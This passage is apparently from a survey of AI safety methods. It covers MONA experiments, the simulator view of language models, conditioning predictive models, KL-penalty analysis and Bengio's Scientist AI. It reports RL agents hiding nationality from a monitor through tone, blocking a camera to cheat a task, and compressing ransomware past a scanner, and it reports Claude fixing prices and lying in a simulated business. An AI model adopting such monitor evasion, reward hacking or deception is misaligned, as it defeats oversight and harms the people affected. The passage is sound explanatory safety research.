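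**Loan applications.** The same model summarised an invented loan application and then decided from its summary alone whether to accept. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the "right" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's income and expenses indicated that decision only 70 percent of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

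MONA reached roughly that figure. The ordinary RL agent exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English. To confirm this, the researchers switched only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's did not change.

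The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so that mentioning nationality was rewarded, and the agent still hid it. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training began. The experiment still shows ordinary RL finding a hidden channel without anyone suggesting one.

The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push both into the hole. Because the setting is small, the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA,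 the agent behaved as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

They could also make the overseer less accurate by adding random noise to a perfect forecast. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it performed well without cheating. When they started from an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA removed the habit. So the method works by changing which behavior is rewarded, and doesn't depend on the agent never having found the trick.

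A fourth setting gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling, including encoding their limits in the size of their opening bids, but never learned to cooperate, so there was no cheating for MONA to prevent. The three successes come from settings where ordinary RL was known to cheat, and two of them had only two steps.

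### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection weakens as the overseer relies more on what actually happens after an action. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer rates an action | What limits it or goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Forecasts how well they could finish the task themselves from there | The agent learns only plans the overseer could carry out |
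| Forecasts how useful it is if the agent carries on | The agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders may spot a trick and bet on its success without reporting it |
| Finishes the task themselves and looks at the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator pays |
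| Has the agent finish the task for real | This is ordinary RL |

They expected the second to be the right choice in most cases and used it in their main experiments. They also tried something close to the fourth on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the result served as the approval. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later step, but it learned a tone that swayed the frozen copy, and the cheating came back. Training that looked only one step ahead didn't prevent this, because the approval now depended on the later result.

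In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Heath (2026) set out to explore this range with the camera setting. He first confirmed the original contrast using result files that DeepMind had released. In those files, the ordinary RL agent blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and did as intended in 7.7 percent, while the MONA agent never blocked it and did as intended in 99.9 percent. The published data therefore match the published claim, but this check was not a second run of the experiment.

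Heath then replaced the perfect forecast with one learned from examples. One simple statistical model estimated the chance that an action led to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it led to cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. His best agent never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9 percent of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Heath pointed out that an agent that has learned almost nothing can neither do the task nor cheat, so the lack of cheating is little evidence of safety. He left approval based on real or simulated results for later work, so the single loan experiment is still the only evidence on that end of the range.

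### What MONA leaves open

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit within a single step. In the test-writing task, an agent could still write code that recognises each test's input and returns the listed answer. An agent could also flatter the reader in a single answer. Farquhar and colleagues argued that people can catch one-step tricks more easily, and that other methods, such as giving the overseer AI assistance, should deal with them. Developers would have to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one and the agent cannot do unacceptable harm in any one of them. This could severely restrict a very capable agent, though nobody knows how much.

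MONA also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't pursue a plan over many steps, because it only removes the reward for doing so. If the agent has picked up a goal from pretraining or another part of its training, MONA gives it no reason to drop the goal, so deceptive alignment remains possible. In that respect, MONA is narrower than what Hubinger wanted.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because it would probably reduce performance and those systems could do only limited harm. They recommended watching for reward hacking instead and correcting it when it appeared. This advice reflected the trade-offs at the time and does not settle whether MONA works on stronger systems. All the training runs that they and Heath described were research experiments, and neither paper mentions a released product trained with MONA.

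They expected the balance to change. Their example is an agent rewarded for making money online that discovers it can send ransomware. A scanner checking its outgoing code would probably catch this. But if the developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code until the scanner misses it. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent wouldn't learn the compression, because the overseer would see no reason to prefer compressed code. They thought developers might need the method once AI systems seemed able to copy themselves, because people could then no longer count on noticing a trick in time to correct it.

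## Language models as simulators

Quantilizers and MONA limit what a system can gain by exploiting its score, but they usually reduce its performance. Pretraining seemed to offer similar protection without that loss. After OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, the most capable general-purpose AI available was a network that had learned only to predict text. Its training had not rewarded it for achieving goals, yet with a suitable prompt it could hold a conversation, tell a story or write computer code. Many alignment researchers had expected the most powerful systems to be trained with RL and to have goals. They now had to work out what kind of system a very capable predictor was, and how to use one safely.

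### One simulator, many characters

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that early researchers spent the 2010s debating whether agents, oracles or "genies", which carry out an order and then wait for the next, would be safest. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that language models are none of these.

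Janus distinguished the simulator, which is the trained network, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes in the text it generates. The simulator is like the laws of physics, which apply equally to a thief and the police officer chasing him. A network can write a poisoner's plans and then the detective's, and it will write the poisoner's death if the plot calls for it. The poisoner has goals, but the network would produce a character with the opposite goals just as readily. Janus claimed that a good enough predictor can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own abilities.

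Pretraining does not reward the network for making text more predictable, gathering computing power or avoiding being switched off, even though one could describe it as an agent that values accurate prediction, and such an agent would have reason to do all three. The training text is fixed, and the network is never scored on predicting text it wrote itself, so it cannot improve its score by making the text easier to predict.

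This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish what is inside the network. It also doesn't show that the network is an oracle, because accurate prediction includes predicting people's mistakes. If most web pages of a certain kind repeat a myth, a good predictor of those pages will repeat it too.

Shanahan and colleagues gave a similar account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). Their simulator is the base model together with the procedure that draws one token after another from its predictions. They considered the simulator more powerful than its characters in one sense, because it can do everything they can. But they wrote that it has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense", although a character can play the part of a full agent. They also warned that a model trained on the whole range of human behaviour can produce disagreeable characters.

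A base model may therefore have no goals itself, but a developer can't get useful work out of it without having it simulate characters, some of which do have goals. As with imitation learning, safety then depends on whom the system copies.

### Predicting careful researchers

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, turned this into a plan. They treated a language model as a predictor of what a camera will record. The "camera" is the whole process by which events leave traces on the internet and developers collect them as training text. A prompt gives the predictor what the camera has already recorded, and the predictor infers what kind of world would have produced that record. For instance, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday.

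*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposed prompting a model with a record that careful people would probably have produced while doing difficult work without AI, and letting it write what they would have written. Its main example was research on AI alignment. The paper left open whether language models are pure predictors, and listed other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and a deceptive agent seeking power. But it argued that prediction was a simple enough objective for training to produce a pure predictor.

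They illustrated the method with GPT-3.5, a GPT-3 successor that OpenAI had also trained with RL. When they gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they added that the text was a technical report from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), it wrote that the report presented a full solution. Changing the supposed author changed what the model wrote. But a prompt can specify only what a document looks like, not whether its claims are true, and a report that claims to solve a problem is much easier to produce than one that solves it.

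Hubinger and colleagues thought some difficulties were manageable. The model might interpret a request for a definitive textbook as an April Fools' joke, so users would need to supply more evidence that it was genuine, such as later reviews. It might also continue the prompt instead of answering it, but companies would have to fix that anyway to sell a useful product. If a company asked a model to simulate Bill Gates giving management advice, the simulated Gates might realize he was in a simulation. Users could reduce that risk by describing plausible situations.

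Getting text from the future was harder. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fakes. If asked for research from 2050, a model like that will probably write what someone today would write while pretending to be in 2050.

### When the likeliest author is a hostile AI

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a model predicting the output of another AI. When they had GPT-3.5 write an essay about the future of AI and then name its author, it named "an AI writer". The better the work users ask for, the more likely it is that an AI produced it. They gave the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, whose players would almost certainly have been people in 1990 but programs in 2022.

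This becomes dangerous if the most likely author is a hostile AI. Suppose a model assigns a chance of 1 in 1,000 that a hostile superintelligence already exists, and expects that such an AI would arrange for any text its users might ask about to appear. How likely the model then is to write as that AI would depends on how surprising the text would be coming from people:

| Text described in the prompt | Chance that people would produce it | Chance that the hostile AI is the author |
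|---|---|---|
| A good research paper | 1 in 10 | About 1 percent |
| A major breakthrough | 1 in 1,000 | About 50 percent |
| A full solution within a year | 1 in 100,000 | About 99 percent |

A model that tries to write what a hostile superintelligence would write can do harm without being superintelligent itself. A person who did this would be a bad adviser, and a model would do more harm because it advises thousands of users.

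Hubinger and colleagues examined several remedies. Users could describe a world in which AI progress has stopped, perhaps because a disaster destroyed chip factories. That lowers the chance that someone builds a hostile AI later, but not the chance that one exists already. Developers could train only on older text, but the model would be less useful. They could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, but a hostile AI might persuade people to write what it wanted.

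Another remedy is to predict many short research projects instead of one long one. Users then can't feed the results of one project into the next, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is more suspicious than research that takes a year. This rules out most forms of amplification, which reuse earlier answers in this way.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are also a problem for language models. Pretraining neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking the effects of its predictions into account. If the model does so, it may make predictions that make the world easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that these could include predictions that lead to people's deaths, because dead people are more predictable than living ones. As with the counterfactual oracle, users could ask about a world in which people ignored the forecast because a random number took an unlikely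 value. But the model might take that value as a sign that an AI had tampered with the number. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI at all.

They also worried about what they called anthropic capture, in which the model might give a high probability to its training data coming from a simulation. An AI that could run such simulations could then influence the model's predictions by choosing what happens in the simulations.

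These dangers would require a far better predictor than GPT-3.5, and the essay with the AI author is only slight evidence that they would arise. Still, Hubinger and colleagues concluded that conditioning can't safely provide abilities beyond those of any conceivable human society, because asking for such abilities practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI. Even a developer with no rivals would face this limit. Hubinger's group considered conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models below that limit.

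### Yudkowsky's objection

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a network which learns from human writing will resemble a human. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. That text probably includes a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list could choose 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403, but the predictor sees 10,403 first and has to find 101. Nobody knows how to do that quickly when the primes have hundreds of digits.

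The difficulty of predicting text isn't limited by the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky concluded that predicting people's writing is harder than being a person, and that it would be surprising if a network trained to do it ended up thinking the way humans do.

One critic accepted that the task of predicting text has no ceiling at the human level but found the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's final claims confused. A reply quoted with *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that people use "GPT" to mean two things, and "simulator" is the right word for one of them. Janus had not claimed that the network thinks like its characters, which would be like claiming that the laws of physics think like people.

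Yudkowsky's point makes a network's human-sounding text less reassuring. Training checks only the predictions, so the network could use methods unlike any person's, and the difference might show in situations that training never covered. Still, the difficulty of prediction doesn't create goals by itself, since a network that could factor enormous numbers would no more have goals than a calculator does. His objection adds to the worry that an accurate imitator contains a powerful planner, but doesn't show that it does.

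### The penalty for leaving the base model

The debate about simulators mostly concerned base models, which are awkward to use because they may answer a question with more questions. In 2021 researchers turned one into a rudimentary assistant by showing it fourteen sample conversations before each request. This was still conditioning, but companies wanted more reliable behaviour, so they trained the models further, often with RL.

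Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward if the new model strays from the old one. Let π₀(x) be the chance that the base model writes answer x, π(x) the chance that the new model does, and r(x) the reward. The new model is trained to maximise

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best probabilities, one sets the derivative with respect to each π(x) to zero while requiring them all to add up to 1. A short proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does this and gives

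$$\ln \pi(x) = \ln \pi_0(x) + \frac{r(x)}{\beta} + \text{constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the base model does something 1 percent of the time, which earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. The rewarded behaviour gets a weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 and the rest keeps its weight of 0.99, so the new chance is 1.48 / 2.47, or about 60 percent. A weaker penalty has a much larger effect, including on very rare behaviour:

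| β | Behaviour that started at 1 percent | Behaviour that started at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 percent | 0.0003 percent |
| 0.2 | 60 percent | 0.015 percent |
| 0.1 | 99.6 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 0.05 | Almost 100 percent | 99.8 percent |

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues argued that this is the same calculation as updating a belief on evidence. The base model supplies the prior (the probabilities before the evidence arrives), and the reward acts as the evidence. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Evidence 148 times as likely if the behaviour occurs changes the odds to 148 to 99, which is again a probability of 60 percent.

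If this is right, RL with the penalty works like a prompt. The model still predicts text, but now it predicts the kind that earns a high reward. Hubinger and colleagues counted such training as a form of conditioning, though they weren't sure that models trained with RLHF remain predictors. Its drawback compared with prompting is that nobody can read what the model has learned from the reward about the author of the text it predicts.

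The formula describes the result of perfectly successful training, whether the reward is good or bad. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a β of 0.2 means that no behaviour can become more than 148 times as likely as in the base model. A quantilizer with q = 1/148 gives similar protection. This protects against a feared behaviour only if the base model gives that behaviour a low enough probability.

### Things a person wouldn't do

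Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalizing an RL system for departing from a base model that predicts a trusted person's behavior doesn't reliably stop the system from doing things that person wouldn't do. A predictor that learns from limited evidence can't rule out everything the person would refuse to do.

An engineer who would never disable a safety alarm leaves it on for 1,000 days. A predictor trained on those days, with no initial information about her, still gives a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that she will disable it tomorrow. If disabling the alarm earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the formula raises that chance to about 96 percent. If the penalty used the engineer's true behaviour instead, the chance would stay at zero, because the formula multiplies the starting chance.

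Cohen and colleagues proved their result using algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They acknowledged that systems in 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly the way they described, but when they trained a language model with reinforcement learning, they found evidence that the theory was plausibly relevant in practice. They proposed replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", so that doubt about whether the person would take an action counts against the action.

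Both groups can be right. Korbak and colleagues described what the penalty computes, and Cohen and colleagues described what can go wrong when the prior is a guess. The result can be a prediction and still be unsafe if it gives weight to things that nobody would do.

The reward is a second weakness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty doesn't fix rewards whose errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose the base model writes a certain useless answer once in a billion times, and a faulty reward model gives it 1,000 points. A new model that writes it 1 percent of the time gains 10 points on average, while its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.15. The penalty is small compared with the gain, and the answers have not improved. This can happen without a planner or a hostile author.

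### What remains after heavy RL

By 2025, companies were training models much more heavily after pretraining, with large gains on tasks whose results a program can check. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defended a version of the simulator view for these systems. They wrote for Anthropic, and much of their evidence concerns its model Claude. In their account, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. When developers reward an answer, the network becomes more likely to simulate the kind of character who would give it.

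The simulator view explains some odd results. Researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, and it began saying in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who sabotages code without being asked is probably malicious. When the users in the training examples asked for flawed code, the same answers didn't make the model broadly malicious, because they no longer suggested a malicious author. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told it was Pangolin, the model replied in German without having seen an example of Pangolin's replies.

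Evidence from inside the networks supports the same view. In a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. It was also active when the network processed quotations from morally dubious characters in its pretraining text. The narrow training seems to have strengthened a character type that the network had already learned.

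But Marks and colleagues also report evidence that the trained models are no longer pure predictors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin flip that would decide the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Its base model gave each side about half in most of the 50 versions of the test. An accurate predictor wouldn't favour heads, because the result of a real coin flip doesn't depend on the Assistant's preferences.

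Marks and colleagues set out a range of explanations. At one extreme, the operating system view, the network is still a neutral simulator and the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text. At the other, the network itself has goals and performs the Assistant as a mask, which people illustrate with a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. In between, the network might have learned a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, the system as a whole deceives the user although neither character does, and checking the characters' honesty wouldn't reveal the deception.

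They gave reasons to expect that agency mostly stays within the Assistant. Pretraining has already taught the network to simulate agents, and reusing that ability is simpler than building a new one. But they noted that RL can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a human character, as it did in the self-taught Go programs. Much more RL might do the same in language models. Their impression was that the persona account had not become less reliable during 2025, though they thought it might later, and they said the evidence didn't settle how complete the account is.

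Even if this account is complete, it no longer offers what attracted people to simulators, which was a way to avoid building agents. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations to increase its profits. It makes no difference to the competitors or their customers whether we attribute this to the Assistant or to the network. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend making the Assistant a better agent by shaping its character, for example by adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

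Other researchers doubt that choosing a character describes the process well. They argue that people don't find out who they are just by narrowing down a fixed set of personalities, because they can also reflect on evidence of their own past behaviour. AI systems have had little room to do this so far, but they are likely to get more. These critics expect a human-like identity to be unstable in an AI that can examine itself. If they are right, the character that developers select in training may differ from the one users meet after long use.

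## Scientist AI, a predictor with no stake in outcomes

A language model first learns to write as people would, including people with goals, and training with rewards then strengthens some of the characters it has learned to imitate. Bengio's group thinks unwanted goals can enter at both stages. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would learn to explain what people write instead of continuing it, and its training would never depend on the effects of its answers.

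Bengio and colleagues presented Scientist AI in February 2025. It combined a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. They proposed using it to speed up scientific research, check the actions of AI agents, and help people design more capable AI safely. On 3 June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop it. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he rejects the idea that people must accept agents to get the benefits of AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio's group released in June 2026 and revised in July, gives a formal account of the central component, the Predictor.

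### Recording who said what

Before training, an automatic process would rewrite every source in the training data as a statement that is definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues call this step epistemic contextualisation. If a bank's chairman announces that the bank is sound, the record would read "The chairman announced in March that the bank is sound", which is true even if the bank is about to fail. A greeting is neither true nor false, but it is true that somebody said it, so the record would state that. Only direct measurements, the results of completed computations, and proven statements would be recorded as plain facts.

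The Predictor then has to judge whether the bank really is sound. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a set of starting beliefs, the prior, once all the evidence has been taken into account:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here Q(y | x) is the Predictor's probability that statement y is true given x, P₀ is the prior, D_n is the set of n records, and P_n is the posterior. The prior assigns probabilities to causal theories and favours short ones. In the simplest version, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. A theory 10 bits longer than its rival therefore starts out about 1,000 times less likely, and the records must be about 1,000 times more probable under it for the two to become equally likely.

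The posterior averages over all the theories, weighted by how likely each one is. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action is dangerous, the average reflects the danger. Ordinary training might produce a model that uses either theory alone.

Suppose one bank in ten in this position is short of money. The chairman of a sound bank would call it sound 95 percent of the time, and the chairman of a bank in trouble would do so 60 percent of the time. The chance that the bank is in trouble, given the announcement, is

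$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.066$$

The announcement lowers the chance from 10 percent to 6.6 percent. A system that imitated chairmen would simply call the bank sound.

### The Explainer

The Predictor can't consider every unobserved fact that might matter, such as whether a bank is secretly in trouble. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a few hidden facts that bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. The output resembles a reasoning model's chain of thought, but every line is a statement with a probability, and training penalises lines whose probabilities contradict one another. People can read these lines to see which facts an answer depends on.

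For each recorded claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible causes of someone making it. This trains the Predictor to judge claims in fields where few plain facts are on record.

Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, facts about the world will explain the records better than facts about how people talk. If a compound has a certain property, that fact can account for what chemists have written about it in many papers. A theory that mentioned only the chemists' habits would have to account for each paper separately. The assumption is plausible for chemistry but less secure where most authors have copied the same mistake and nobody has measured anything, because the records then contain little evidence of what is true. Bengio and colleagues call it a premise that developers should test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when someone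 rephrases or translates the question. They promise less for moral disputes, where the system can record who called an act wrong but has no guarantee of finding the moral truth.

### Training with no stake in the outcome

The Predictor's training must also meet a condition called consequence invariance, which means that nothing in the training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers do in the world. Developers may not choose between two saved versions by comparing their effects after release, even to favour the one whose answers prevented harm, since that would select for influence. They can record any changes an answer causes and include them in the data for a later training run. The Predictor therefore learns to forecast the effects of publishing an answer, but training does not reward it for causing them.

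The training score J(Q) measures how far the Predictor is from the posterior, and is zero only when the two are equal. More computing power should bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, whereas in RL it can help the agent find new ways to cheat.

Ordinary pretraining already has much of this property, but it also teaches a model to imitate people with goals. The argument therefore depends on contextualisation, the step meant to keep those goals out.

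Bengio and colleagues also give consequence invariance a mathematical form. If two futures are equally likely given everything known so far, swapping their labels should make no difference to training. In one of their examples, a counter starts at 0 and keeps moving one step up or down. The chance of an upward step depends on the published forecast, and any forecast between 25 and 75 percent makes itself correct, so a predictor could steer the counter without ever being wrong. Let b(z) be the forecast chance of an upward step from position z, minus one half. Since up and down are interchangeable, a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

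$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

At 0 it must therefore give an upward step a probability of exactly 50 percent. A predictor steering the counter towards 10 would favour upward steps at 0, which breaks the rule. A predictor steering towards 0 would favour upward steps below 0 and downward steps above 0, which the rule allows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided mistakes. They also admit that this symmetry is difficult to verify from outside.

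### From question to answer

The Predictor only returns probabilities. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, decides what to ask and what to release, and a guardrail inside the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the harm a release might do. A question about the bank would pass through the system like this:

1. A newspaper asks how likely a run on the bank is this month. The scaffold turns this into the statement "The bank suffers a run this month".
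2. The Explainer proposes a hidden fact, that the bank is short of money. The Predictor puts its probability at 6.6 percent.
3. The Predictor estimates a 50 percent chance of a run if the bank is short of money and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. The weighted average is 0.066 × 0.5 + 0.934 × 0.02, or about 5 percent.
4. The scaffold asks the Predictor what would happen if the newspaper published this figure. A forecast q is consistent if the Predictor would still give q after allowing for the effect of publishing it.
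5. The guardrail compares the risk of harm from publishing with the risk from giving no answer, and the scaffold releases the forecast or withholds it.

As in the earlier oracle example, forecasts of 5 percent and 90 percent would both be consistent, because the alarming one would start a panic. Armstrong and O'Rorke dealt with this by hiding some answers from readers. In Scientist AI the scaffold makes the choice by written rules that people can inspect. Let H be the harm its designers want to avoid, here the run itself, and let c be the situation in which the scaffold would release the forecast. The guardrail calculates

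$$\Delta = \max\Big(0,\ \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{publish } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{no answer})\Big)$$

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. The scaffold withholds the forecast if Δ reaches a threshold α. With α = 0.7, a release may at most roughly double the odds of harm:

| Forecast | Chance of a run if published | Odds compared with no answer | Δ | Decision |
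|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 percent | The same | 0 | Release |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 171 times as high | 5.1 | Withhold |

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that *Safety from Honesty* moves the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts into the scaffold without removing it. The 2026 paper also suggests giving the guardrail a range of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose the evidence leaves the chance of harm anywhere between 1 and 8 percent, and the limit is 5 percent. A single estimate of 4 percent would pass, but a guardrail that used the top of the range would stop the release or refer it to a person.

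### The safety bound

A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would be honest, but real training stops short of that. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce an imperfect Predictor that is dangerous. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same training score. Their theorem says that

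$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The left side is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous after t steps of training. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion.

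The proof takes a few lines. In every band, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is too. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebra once one accepts the limit on C_bad. The case for safety therefore depends on their reasons for thinking that C_bad and R_shell are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to many users who were healthy at the start. Suppose that to cause this harm, the guardrail would have to pass 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users, and that 1 Predictor in 100 would make any particular one of these mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is an illustration,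 and their theorem does not assume independence.

Mistakes made by one network often have a common cause, however. A Predictor that had misunderstood how people become dependent on a chatbot might pass all 10,000 replies for that one reason. The result changes enormously with the number of separate misunderstandings that the harm requires:

| Independent mistakes needed | Share of Predictors that make them all |
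|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Bengio and colleagues recognise this possibility. They write that a Predictor would be dangerous if it had a systematic misunderstanding that led to the harm, and that the rarity argument weakens if the relevant mistakes barely affect the training score. They expect such misunderstandings to conflict with other things the Predictor has learned, which would lower its score. This is reasonable for broad confusions, but nobody has yet shown it for a particular kind of harm.

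The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence invariance. No reward leads training towards dangerous Predictors, so training can concentrate on them only by accident. This is a good reason to think that training won't search for harmful behaviour, as RL can. But a simple rule, such as treating familiar-sounding advice as safe, could still earn a good score and accidentally let harmful replies through.

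Neither number can be computed in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar scores. This search could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. Sampling from the bands that matter is especially difficult because they contain networks that predict well, and a network with random settings almost never does.

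### Harms outside the theorem

The rarity argument covers only harms that need large or coordinated errors. It does not cover a bank run that a single bad forecast by the guardrail could start.

Safety is also relative to the posterior, which may be wrong. If no record suggests that two medicines are dangerous together, an honest Predictor may give the combination a low risk, and the guardrail will let it through. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or harm done by people using accurate answers. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the result, and it considers only one Predictor at a time.

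Even the perfect posterior might not be safe behind the guardrail, because small permitted risks can add up. If each release may add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, 50 releases could add 5, multiplying the odds by about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole series of releases is safe. They suggest setting a fixed limit on the system's total risk across releases, but leave the details for later work.

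The press release that accompanied the paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance of a dangerous result as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". Those conditions include a working contextualisation process, for which the paper gives only requirements. To cover the whole training set, the process would have to determine who is claiming what in billions of passages, and which statements count as measurements. If a language model did this sorting, its errors would enter the Predictor's data. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors, and recommend quality checks and more cautious answers. They leave attacks on the process for later work.

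### Knowledge the Predictor doesn't state

A network may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose a network's internal calculations indicate that a plan will let an AI escape, but the network outputs a low probability of escape. The guardrail receives only that probability.

The Explainer is meant to reduce this problem, because the Predictor must give probabilities for the reasons behind an answer as well as for the answer itself. If it rated each reason honestly, a false conclusion would conflict with those ratings and worsen its score. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this works only for knowledge the system can put into words. A planner hidden in the network could still give sensible explanations and lie about a few crucial risks. They respond that such lies would have to be coordinated,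 and that coordinated errors should be rare. This argument relies on the same unmeasured numbers as the safety bound, so it adds no independent protection.

### Agency in the scaffold

A system that only predicts can't search a database or run an experiment. Bengio and colleagues accept that useful AI must do such things, and assign them to the scaffold, where people can read the goals in ordinary code. The Predictor may use search results as evidence, but only after contextualisation, and its training never rewards it for directing the search.

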